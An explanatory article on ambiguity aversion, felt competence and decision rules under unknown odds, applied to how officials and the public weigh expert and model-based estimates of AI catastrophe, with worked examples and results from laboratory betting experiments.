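# Ambiguity aversion, felt competence and the weight people give to AI risk estimates

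## What is the difference between unknown odds and an AI risk estimate people distrust?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a bet with known odds over one with unknown odds that seems equally likely to win. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly with small wagers on coloured balls. The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky later proposed the competence hypothesis, which holds that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one on a subject they feel they know about. Both ideas may help explain how people respond to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), where officials, company staff and researchers have to act on probabilities for events that have never happened.

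An AI risk estimate is a stated probability, or a range, for a serious harm from AI or for an event that could lead to one. Many people distrust such estimates, and this distrust is distinct from ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of unknown odds. A person can think an estimate is wrong without minding unknown odds, and the reverse is also possible, so the two reactions call for different remedies.

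### Known and unknown odds

The probability of a coin or die outcome can be based on how often it happens, but there is no such record for human extinction. The usual solution is to treat probability as a degree of belief and measure it by the bets a person would accept. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that someone who believes something to degree one third is willing to bet on it at 2 to 1. Staking $1 to win $2 would then break even on average, since 1/3 × $2 − 2/3 × $1 = 0. On this view, people can hold probabilities about anything they would bet on, even without statistics.

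The statistician Leonard Savage turned the idea into a set of axioms in 1954. If a person's choices obey them, an observer can work back from the choices to the person's probabilities. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, holds that when two options pay the same in some case, that case should not affect which option one prefers. Savage's approach seemed to leave little room for an older distinction by the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 had separated "risk", which numbers can express, from an uncertainty that they cannot. (Decision theorists still use "risk" for uncertainty with known probabilities, which clashes with the everyday sense in "AI risk". The phrase "known odds" avoids the clash.)

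In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red. The player bets on a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if it matches. Most people do not care which colour they back within either urn. But most would rather draw from the 50–50 urn, whether the bet is on red or black.

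No probability fits both choices. Call the chance of red in the unknown urn *p*, so that the chance of black is 1 − *p*:

- Preferring the known urn for red implies *p* < 1/2.
- Preferring the known urn for black implies 1 − *p* < 1/2, and so *p* > 1/2.

A second puzzle tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. People very often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Yellow wins under both bets in the second pair, so by the principle it should not affect the choice, and a person who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". In each pair, they instead choose the bet whose odds they know. Red is exactly 30 of the 90 balls and "black or yellow" is exactly 60, while "red or yellow" could be anything from 30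 to 90.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, since he put imaginary bets to people "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". He cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman, whose results agreed with his. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which also breaks the axioms. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson sided with the axioms. When Ellsberg tried the bets on Savage, Savage made choices that broke his own rules and, on reflection, still wanted to stick with those choices. If people could first draw two balls from the unknown urn and saw one red and one black, they would pay somewhat more to bet on it, but still much less than to bet on the known urn.

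Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider not only the size of the prize and the likelihood of winning it, but also the quality of their information about that likelihood. He called this third factor "ambiguity" and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of information, if the information conflicts. The signs of ambiguity he listed included wide differences between people's expectations and low confidence in their own estimates. One of his examples of an ambiguous prospect was the result of research and development.

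AI risk shows these signs. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes answers from 1,321 AI researchers on the probability of an existential catastrophe. The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers to put into them, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject. Agreement alone would not settle the matter. Language models given the same question as the researchers clustered near 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they may agree because they were trained on much the same text.

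AI risk differs from Ellsberg's urns in one respect. Ellsberg's player gets no estimate of the unknown odds, while people judging an AI risk are usually given one and can ask where it came from.

### Where the estimates come from

Some estimates come from models, which compute a probability or an expected loss from explicit assumptions. A model may simulate AI progress, multiply a chain of probabilities, or combine experts' estimates of separate steps. SaferAI has published a detailed example of the last kind for cyber attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000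 of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would be $15 million.

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to find because data on harms traceable to AI are scarce. For one ransomware scenario, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how AI would change each quantity, given an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess and a range, discussed disagreements with the others and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges, one expert at a time, and combined them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. The study also used language models in place of the experts for all nine of its scenarios.

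In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The size of the increase depended heavily on who supplied the inputs. In the ransomware scenario, the increase implied by the human experts' figures was far larger than the one implied by the language models' figures, and could be more than ten times as large. Among the experts whose estimates were far from the group's average, some gave suitably wide ranges and others hardly adjusted theirs. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, so a reader who distrusts those numbers agrees with the people who built the model.

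Expert panels ask directly for the final probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel that puts questions every month to 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The panel also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research, 2026) reports the results. One question asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

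The same wave asked about something much worse, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Here the answers depended on how fast AI improves. The slow scenario has AI as a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities were:

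| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the table, rapid progress multiplies the probability by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. A single estimate doesn't show what speed of progress it assumes, so an expert who says 2% and one who says 10% may disagree only about how fast AI will progress.

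The last source is a person's own intuition. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Other people's figures vary widely, as one would expect of guesses. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, has declined to give a figure but thinks the outcome is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

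The sources overlap. SaferAI's model relies on the judgement of nine people, and a panellist may consult any number of models before answering. But the sources differ in how closely a sceptic can examine their estimates. Someone who doubts SaferAI's result can change the step that seems wrong and see how the total changes. Someone who doubts a panel's estimate can look at the spread of answers and the reasons forecasters wrote down. Someone who doubts a gut feeling can do little except decide how much to trust the person's instincts.

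### Doubting a number and holding back from it

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report, Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and was not making a prediction. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

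Huang distrusts an estimate that he thinks has no basis, and he does not adopt it. Hinton's position is closer to that of the player at the unknown urn. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he had told the BBC's *Newsnight* earlier that month that 10% was not unreasonable, that nobody knows how to produce a proper estimate, and that it would be silly to say only 1%. He can rule some values out, as Ellsberg's player can rule out an urn with no red balls when 30 are certainly in it, but he cannot settle on one. Unknown odds do not stop him from acting. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

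People can discount an estimate when they form a belief or when they make a choice. Suppose a hospital director thinks there is a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down her network next year. That 2% is her prior, the probability she holds before seeing any forecast. A model then puts the chance at 10%. If she raises her estimate to 4% and plans for that, she has moved only a quarter of the way to the model's figure, so she is discounting in belief. Now suppose she accepts 10% as her own best guess, but spends less on preventing the attack than she would on preventing an equally damaging flood that has hit the site one year in ten and costs the same to prevent. She is discounting in choice, giving the estimate less weight in her decision because its odds are uncertain.

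Knight had already described forming an estimate and judging its worth as "two separate exercises of judgment". Ellsberg explained why the second cannot simply be treated as part of the first. One's probability for an event should already reflect any evidence about how likely it is, so what remains is a judgement about how far to rely on the estimate as a whole. An adjustment in belief, by contrast, changes the number itself, as when a forecaster at AI Futures, a group that simulates AI progress, cut the model's 70% for one milestone to 60%.

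Both kinds of discounting can produce the same behaviour. In either case, the hospital's cyber budget comes out lower than a flat 10% would justify, so an auditor who saw only the budget could not say why. Somebody has to ask the director for her probability as well. Even her answer may not fully explain the budget, since people who agree on the odds can still make different decisions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two decisionmakers who accept identical forecasts may differ in their values, their constraints and their tolerance for uncertain harm. For example, a government that does nothing about a 10% forecast may believe it fully but lack the money to act.

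Unknown odds of a disaster can instead be a reason to spend more on preventing it. The worst-case rule has this effect because it judges each option by the least favourable of the probabilities considered possible.

All of this assumes that people discount model-based estimates of AI risk, which itself needs testing. Public complaints do little to establish it. Huang was objecting to another man's intuition, and so was Shendruk (2026), who in *Stop trusting the extinction math* criticised a forecast of more than 10% within a decade by Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Neither was rejecting a model's output in favour of private judgement. There is also evidence that people readily raise their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a gathering at Harvard University after which 60% of the attendees with little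 prior knowledge of the subject raised their probability of an AI catastrophe, and none of them lowered it. But the audience already leaned towards concern, and they were responding to arguments made in person, which may work quite differently from a figure in a report. A direct test would show people the same probability, tell some that it came from a model and others that it came from a panel or an individual, and record both what they then believed and what they chose.

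## Does disliking unknown odds make people take AI risk less seriously?

Disliking unknown odds can lead people to do more or less about AI risk, depending on what they are unsure of. Being unsure how dangerous AI is gives them a reason to pay for protection, but being unsure whether the protection works gives them a reason not to.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a country 100 units. Its government's advisers cannot agree on the chance, but they all put it between 1% and 10%. (The figures are invented, though the expert panel's medians for 2100 span a similar range.) A precaution costs 3 units and halves the chance. If the chance is *p*, the expected loss is:

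- 100*p* without the precaution, which is between 1 and 10;
- 3 + 50*p* with it, which is between 3.5 and 8.

The expected losses with and without the precaution are equal when *p* is 6%. At the middle of the range, 5.5%, the expected loss is 5.5 without the precaution and 5.75 with it. A government that averaged over the range would therefore narrowly decide against paying.

### Rules for choosing under unknown odds

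The worst-case rule got its standard form from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*. It values an option *a* as

*V*(*a*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of EU(*a*, *p*)

where *C* is the set of probabilities the person considers and EU(*a*, *p*) is the option's expected utility if *p* is right. The person chooses the option with the highest *V*. In the example, that means comparing the largest expected loss of each option, which is 10 without the precaution and 8 with it. A government that follows the rule pays.

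Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for ordinary expected utility. One of the usual axioms requires that mixing two options with the same third option never change their ranking. They weakened it to apply only when the third option is a sure thing. They also added an axiom of "uncertainty aversion", which says that if a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them must be at least as good as either. This might appeal to someone who doesn't care whether to bet on red or black in Ellsberg's unknown urn, because letting a fair coin pick the colour makes the chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the urn contains.

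The worst-case rule ignores everything but the least favourable probability. A softer version, α-maxmin, also counts the most favourable one. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, use it in this form:

*V*(*a*) = α × (minimum of EU) + (1 − α) × (maximum of EU)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on the worst case, so α = 1 is the worst-case rule. In the example, the weighted loss is 1 + 9α without the precaution and 3.5 + 4.5α with it. The precaution is better when α exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56.

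Both rules use only the ends of the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed one that uses every probability in it:

*V*(*a*) = the sum, over all *p*, of μ(*p*) × φ(EU(*a*, *p*))

Here μ(*p*) is how likely the person thinks it is that *p* is the right probability, and φ is a curve that expresses the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to averaging. If φ bends downwards, a bad expected result counts for more than an equally large good one, and the person is averse to ambiguity.

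In the example, suppose the government has two equally credible advisers, one who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 10%. Let φ penalise each expected loss by its square. Without the precaution, the average penalty is (1² + 10²)/2 = 50.5, equal to the penalty for a sure loss of about 7.1. With the precaution, it is (3.5² + 8²)/2 = 38.1, equal to the penalty for a sure loss of about 6.2, so the government pays for the precaution.

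| Rule | Loss without precaution | Loss with precaution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 5.5 | 5.75 | Don't pay |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.7 | 7.3 | 6.65 | Pay |
| Smooth model, squared losses | 7.1 | 6.2 | Pay |
| Worst case | 10 | 8 | Pay |

All three ambiguity-averse rules favour the precaution because it works like insurance. It raises the loss if AI turns out fairly safe and lowers it if AI turns out dangerous, so the range of expected losses shrinks from 9 units to 4.5. In this case ambiguity aversion gives the 10% estimate more weight than its credibility alone would, which is the opposite of discounting it.

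The smooth model also separates information from caution, which the worst-case rule does not. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that someone who follows the worst-case rule with a wide set *C* may have poor information, or may have good information and be very cautious. In the smooth model, μ represents the person's information and φ represents their caution. This matches the difference between discounting in belief and discounting in choice. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose experts report different probabilities and who trusts some of them more than others. An official who reads several AI forecasts is in much the same position.

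### When the precaution is the uncertain part

The precaution in the example was certain to halve the risk, but real precautions may do harm. A strict national rule might push AI development to a country with weaker safeguards. Suppose the precaution still halves the original risk but may also add 0 to 6 percentage points of new risk. The expected loss with it then runs from 3.5 to 14, while the loss without it still runs from 1 to 10. The worst-case rule now favours doing nothing, because the highest expected loss is 10 without the precaution and 14 with it.

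Under α-maxmin, doing nothing is better by 2.5 + 1.5α, so more aversion to ambiguity strengthens the case against the precaution. Even a small backfire can reverse the worst-case rule, which favours doing nothing once the precaution could add more than 2 points of risk. Above 4.5 points, the precaution has the wider range of expected losses, so ambiguity aversion itself counts against it.

Aversion to ambiguity can also discourage action when the precaution can't backfire, if people judge each project by the good it does. The government in the earlier examples looked instead at the country's total expected loss. Suppose a donor is choosing between two projects that each cost 3 units. The AI precaution averts half of *p* × 100, which is between 0.5 and 5 units of expected loss. The rival project, such as a flood barrier, averts 2.6 for certain. The precaution is slightly better on average,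 at 2.75. A donor who follows the worst-case rule compares 0.5 with 2.6 and chooses the barrier, as does anyone who puts a weight above 8/15 (about 0.53) on the worst case.

The same rule can instead be applied to the total loss, including the money spent. With the precaution, the total lies between 3.5 and 8. With the barrier, the AI risk remains in full and the total lies between 1.4 and 10.4, so the worst-case rule now favours the precaution. The donor's money, the projects and the probabilities are the same as before, and the choice changes only because the aversion applies to a different quantity.

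Greaves and colleagues, philosophers at Oxford, think that many people who want to do good reason about the difference they make. They suggest that disliking ambiguity about that difference may be why some donors prefer global health projects to work against human extinction, even when they accept that the extinction work does more good on average. Trials of health projects limit how far estimates of their effect can reasonably vary. Estimates for asteroid deflection are also fairly firm, but those for work against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI mostly rest on guesswork. A donor who dislikes ambiguity about the total state of the world has no such reason to avoid AI work, because that total is already highly ambiguous and nothing suggests that AI work would make it more ambiguous.

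Their evidence that people reason like this is anecdotal, and one of their footnotes weakens the contrast between health projects and work to prevent extinction. The long-run effects of both may be equally uncertain, and a donor who counted those effects would no longer see the health project as the option with known odds.

They also show that this attitude can leave everyone worse off. Two people each choose between Ellsberg's known and unknown urns. One ball comes out of each urn. One person wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from his is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more, say 10.5.

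If both women choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so the unknown urn is certain to save 10.5 lives and the known urn 10. But each woman considers only her own chance of winning, which is uncertain with the unknown urn. If she puts it between 40% and 60%, she picks the known urn whenever her α is above about 0.62. Two funders of AI safety research would face the same problem if each could back one of two rival approaches, exactly one of which will work. Each might choose a safer project instead, although they could guarantee a success by backing one approach each.

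Caring about the difference one makes also favours doing nothing, because doing nothing makes a difference of exactly zero. After its cost, the original precaution with no backfire has an effect between a loss of 2.5 and a gain of 2, so it fails the worst-case rule applied to the difference, although it passed the same rule applied to the total. The essay *Better difference-making views* similarly objects that risk aversion about the difference one makes may lead to general inaction, since almost any act could backfire in many ways. It extends some of its objections to ambiguity aversion.

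### How much a change in the estimate matters

People may also respond weakly to differences between probabilities, and this can blunt the effect of a new estimate whether or not they dislike ambiguity. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, measure the effect with what they call source functions. A source is a group of events that arise in the same way, such as draws from one urn or daily changes in a stock index. From a person's choices within a source, the researchers infer a probability *P*(*E*) for each event. They then value a bet that pays *x* if *E* happens, and a smaller amount *y* otherwise, as

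*V* = *w*(*P*(*E*)) × *u*(*x*) + (1 − *w*(*P*(*E*))) × *u*(*y*)

where *u* is the utility of money and *w* is the source function, which turns a probability into a weight in the decision. Someone who takes probabilities at face value has *w*(*p*) = *p*. A person can have one source function for known odds and another for a particular kind of unknown odds, and the difference between them is the person's attitude to ambiguity.

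To summarise the shape of the curve, the researchers fit a straight line *c* + *sp* to the part between 0 and 1. They define two indexes:

- insensitivity is 1 − *s*, which is high when the line is flat and a change in probability hardly changes the weight;
- pessimism is 1 − *s* − 2*c*, which is high when the line lies low and good outcomes get little weight.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this on 67 students with two urns of eight balls. One urn held a ball of each of eight colours, and the other held an unknown mixture of the same colours. Winning bets paid €25. Insensitivity was 0.19 for the known urn and 0.31 for the unknown one, where pessimism was also higher. When a bet had a 7 in 8 chance of winning, its median weight was 0.94 in the known urn and 0.82 in the unknown one. When the chance was one half or less, the weights did not differ significantly between the urns.

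The indexes imply slopes of 0.81 for known odds and 0.69 for unknown odds. In the AI example, halving a 5.5% chance is worth 2.75 units at face value. With these slopes it would feel worth about 2.2 units if the odds were known and 1.9 if they were not, so the 3-unit precaution would look worse. Removing the risk altogether would feel worth about 17 units if the odds were unknown, because the line for unknown odds starts at 0.135 and gives a 5.5% chance a weight of about 0.17. Someone like this would find the catastrophe alarming and still see little point in halving its chance. The calculation is only an illustration, because the students bet on gains and no chance in the experiment was smaller than 1 in 8.

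Insensitivity also limits the effect of better forecasting. If a new model moved the government's estimate from 2% to 8%, the weight on the catastrophe would rise by about 4 points instead of 6. Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, attributes insensitivity to the difficulty of telling levels of likelihood apart, which is harder when the odds are unknown. He treats aversion as a separate effect that comes from motive. The two effects combine to make people avoid unknown odds when a gain is likely, but they oppose each other when it is unlikely, so people may then be neutral or even prefer unknown odds.

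### Gains, losses and the size of the probability

A catastrophe is a loss, and experiments suggest that attitudes to ambiguity differ between losses and gains. The standard survey of these experiments is Trautmann and van de Kuilen's *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015). According to Ganguli's *Ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (2024), people commonly avoid unknown odds when a gain is fairly likely or a loss is unlikely, and are commonly neutral or prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely or a loss is fairly likely. Baillon and Bleichrodt's *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (2015) found the same fourfold pattern with bets on stock indices, so it is not limited to experiments with urns.

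Earlier studies often used different methods for gains and losses, which alone could have produced the pattern. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann used one method throughout in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), a working paper later published as *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018). They gave each of 501 people €20 and a single type of bet. Four groups faced pure gains or pure losses. People could bet on a bag of 100 coloured chips whose mixture they knew or on one whose mixture they didn't. They chose their colour for the unknown bag before learning what the bets were, so they had no reason to think the experimenters had rigged it.

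The researchers also had each person compare the unknown bag with a series of known ones to find the known odds that seemed equally good. They classed people as neutral if these odds were 50% with two colours and 10% with ten, as symmetry between the colours would suggest.

| Bet | Share choosing the unknown bag, everyone | Share choosing it, leaving out neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance to win €20 | 39% | 15% |
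| 10% chance to win €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 50% chance to lose €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance to lose €20 | 63% | 28% |

Between 63% and 78% of each group was neutral toward ambiguity. The rest followed the fourfold pattern, but they numbered only 17 to 26 per group. The working paper called ambiguity aversion the exception because, among these four bets, the full groups showed it only for the 50% chance of a gain.

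The last row is closest to a small AI risk estimate, and its two columns show conflicting results. In the group as a whole, a clear majority preferred the unknown chance of a loss. The shares imply that 39 of the 48 people classed as neutral chose the unknown bag, far more than the even split expected if they were indifferent. Some may have had a mild liking for unknown odds that the classification was too coarse to detect. The evidence that people are especially wary of unlikely losses with unknown odds is therefore weaker than the surveyed pattern suggests.

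Most AI forecasts also combine a small chance of disaster with large benefits, so AI is not a pure loss. Kocher and colleagues tested a similar bet, with a 10% chance of losing €10 and a 90% chance of winning €10. In a straight choice, 58% took the bag with unknown odds, which is not reliably different from half. In the series of comparisons, the median person saw the unknown bag as equal to one with a known 12% chance of losing, which suggests slight aversion. Because the two methods gave results that lean in opposite directions, they provide little basis for predicting how people will treat a small chance of an AI disaster.

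Averages also hide large differences between people. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, measured attitudes six times in a broad population sample, using questions on financial markets and climate change. Aversion and insensitivity varied widely between people, but each person's attitudes were stable over time and largely the same for both topics. If the same holds for AI, two officials who read the same uncertain forecast may react in opposite ways for years, and more discussion may not lead them to agree.

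### Small estimates: the case of drinking water

Most laboratory bets concern small sums and chances of 10% or more, while many estimates of AI risk are far lower. Surveys about environmental hazards come closer to the public's situation. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked Americans whether they would pay a stated yearly sum to remove BPA (a chemical that some plastic bottles release), the weed killer atrazine or traces of prescription drugs from their drinking water. The average household was willing to pay about $150 a year for each.

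People who were unsure whether a hazard affected them were willing to pay nearly as much as those who thought it did:

| Does the hazard affect you? | BPA, per year | Atrazine, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $205 | $229 |
| Not sure | $174 | $168 |
| No | $60 | $83 |

If "not sure" meant even odds, that group's payments should have been halfway between those of the other two groups, at about $133 for BPA and $156 for atrazine. They were higher for both chemicals, and much higher for BPA. This looks like ambiguity aversion, but the surveys did not include a question about probability, and some people who said "not sure" may have thought exposure likely. The payments were also hypothetical.

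Viscusi and colleagues consider the sums an overreaction. They assume that preventing one death is worth $10 million, and at that value the sums would make sense if each hazard killed about 5,000 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. The available evidence suggests the true numbers are very low. Households also became less willing to pay to remove the drugs as news stories accumulated. Later respondents were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to accept yearly costs of $100 to $200. The researchers think the coverage made the hazard less novel and less ambiguous, but the later surveys also came after the financial crisis of autumn 2008, which gave households other reasons to save.

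These results suggest that a small, vague AI risk estimate can raise public concern well beyond what its size would justify. But the survey respondents were considering complete removal of the hazard, which few AI policies promise. Someone who is insensitive to likelihood would pay a lot to remove a risk but little to halve it, so public alarm about AI may not lead to support for partial measures.

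### Large estimates

For large estimates, the evidence points the other way. The expert panel's median estimate of the chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 was 62%. When the chance of a loss is moderate or high, most studies find neutrality or a preference for unknown odds, according to the review in *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*. In the bets by Kocher and colleagues that mixed gains and losses, the clearest result came from a 90% chance of losing €10 and a 10% chance of winning €10. In that bet, 67% of participants chose the bag with unknown odds, and the series of comparisons gave the same result.

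A preference for unknown odds can lead officials to reject a worthwhile precaution. Suppose the advisers put the chance of a costly AI accident between 40% and 80%, the accident would again cost 100 units, and halving the chance costs 28. A government that used the midpoint would expect a loss of 60 without the precaution and 58 with it, so it would pay for the precaution. A more hopeful official, who puts a weight of only 0.3 on the worst case, sees a loss of 52 without the precaution and 54 with it, and so rejects it. The official may say that the forecast is too uncertain to act on. The uncertainty makes the danger easier for the official to accept, because the lower figure might be right.

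## Do people prefer their own judgement when they feel knowledgeable?

People often prefer a bet on their own judgement to a lottery with the same chance of winning, but mainly on subjects they feel they know. The evidence comes from laboratory bets, none of them about AI. Most were small wagers by American students on sport, elections and general knowledge.

Bets on coloured chips cannot show this effect, because nobody has expertise in guessing the contents of a bag that someone else filled. People differ widely in how much they know, and think they know, about AI. An engineer who trains AI systems and a legislator who has never seen one trained may rely on the same 10% risk estimate to very different degrees.

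### Credit and blame

Heath and Tversky (1991) argue in *Preference and Belief* that willingness to bet depends on how likely an event seems, how precise that estimate is, and how well the person feels they understand the subject. The competence hypothesis concerns this last factor. People judge their competence by comparing what they know with what could be known. Experience raises felt competence, and a reminder of missing information lowers it, especially if somebody else has that information.

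On this view, people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn because someone could know its contents and they do not. The same idea explains a result from Heath and Tversky, who let 184 people choose between betting on whether a random stock would rise or fall tomorrow and betting on whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without checking the newspaper. Most (67%) chose to bet on tomorrow's movement, which nobody could know yet. Ambiguity aversion does not explain this preference, because the odds are equally vague in both bets.

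Heath and Tversky thought part of the reason might be habit, since people usually do better in situations they understand and may expect this even where it isn't true. But Heath and Tversky put more weight on credit and blame. A football fan who predicts a result correctly can claim to know the game, and can call a wrong prediction an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets little credit for a correct guess and looks ignorant after a wrong one, while a lottery brings neither credit nor blame.

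A simple formula, which is not in their paper, makes the idea concrete. If *p* is the chance of winning, a bet is worth

*p* × (prize + credit) − (1 − *p*) × blame

A lottery with an even chance of a $15 prize is worth $7.50. The football bet, with the same prize and chance, is worth $7.75 to a fan who values the credit for winning at $1 and minds the blame for losing as much as losing 50 cents. It is worth $6.60 to a novice who would get 20 cents' worth of credit for winning and $2 worth of blame for losing.

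Heath and Tversky limited the argument to educated guesses. When people expect experts to know all the facts, an expert's failure may be more embarrassing than a novice's.

The competence hypothesis implies that people will back their own judgement on familiar subjects and take the lottery on unfamiliar ones. Ambiguity aversion cannot produce this mixture. A lottery with 75 winning chips in 100 has known odds, while a person's feeling of being 75% sure is vague, so someone who dislikes unknown odds should take the lottery whatever the subject. Someone who likes unknown odds should always back their own judgement.

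### Betting on one's own answers

In the first of Heath and Tversky's five experiments, 55 students answered 30 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, on subjects such as history, geography and sport. They stated how sure they were of each answer, from 25% for a guess to 100%. They then chose between betting on the answer and entering a lottery that they would win with the probability they had just stated. One group played for money and the other for course credit.

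| Stated confidence | Bet on own answer, paid group | Bet on own answer, unpaid group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| 50% to 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% to 100% | 55% | 69% |

Students preferred the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and their own answers when it was higher. The researchers then repeated the experiment with lotteries whose chance of winning was slightly above or below the stated confidence. At 75% confidence, 70% of choices still favoured the student's own answer over a lottery with a 6% higher chance of winning.

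The students' apparent preference for betting on what they knew could have come from misusing the probability scale, because confidence and knowledge rose together in these questions. The second experiment separated confidence from knowledge by also asking people to rate their knowledge of each item. For five weeks, 20 students predicted the results of 14 football games a week. At any given level of confidence above 50%, they were more willing to bet on games they felt they knew about.

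Heath and Tversky then ran the test at the Republican National Convention in August 1988, where 100 volunteer workers estimated George Bush's chances of carrying each of 13 states in that year's presidential election. The volunteers also preferred to bet on states they felt they knew. For their home state, 70% chose to bet on their own prediction rather than on the lottery.

The earlier bets did not show whether people choose their own judgement simply because they expect to win. The third experiment therefore used topics that people knew well but could not predict with confidence. In it, 108 students answered open questions about 12 future events, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. Someone who follows films closely may still think their best guess is probably wrong. The table shows how often students chose their own guess over the matched lottery.

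| Felt knowledge | Guess below 50% likely | Guess at least 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 36% | 58% |
| High | 61% | 69% |

Felt knowledge mattered most for the long shots, where it raised the share from 36% to 61%. This is relevant to AI risk because many estimates of it are well below 50%.

### Feeling knowledgeable and being right

For their fourth experiment, Heath and Tversky recruited 23 students who rated themselves strong in politics and weak in football, or the reverse. Each student predicted the 1988 presidential election result in 20 states and the results of 20 football games, and gave a probability for each prediction. Part of their pay depended on a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The researchers then built sets of three bets with equal stated chances of winning: a prediction from the student's strong subject, one from the weak subject and a lottery.

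The mean rank (1 is best) was 1.64 for the strong subject, 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weak subject. The strong subject came first in 56% of the rankings. Dislike of unknown odds could explain why the weak subject came below the lottery, but not why the strong subject came above it.

The students most liked betting on their predictions in their strong subject, but those bets won least often. These predictions came true 60% of the time, compared with 64% for predictions in their weak subject, while the lotteries would have won 69% of the time. Choosing the lottery every time would have earned the students 15% more than always betting on their strong subject.

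The comparison needs care, because it holds stated confidence constant. It does not show that the students knew less about their strong subject. It shows that they overstated their chances more where they felt knowledgeable, and then paid to bet on those overstated chances. Other bets in the same paper had a similar result:

| What people bet on | Own judgement won | Matched lottery won |
|---|---|---|
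| Football games | 64% | 73% |
| States in the 1988 election | 78% | 80% |
| Ranges meant to be 80% certain | 69% | 80% |

For the last row, 93 people gave ranges for quantities such as the driving distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Most preferred betting on their own range to a lottery with an 80% chance of winning, although their ranges were too narrow.

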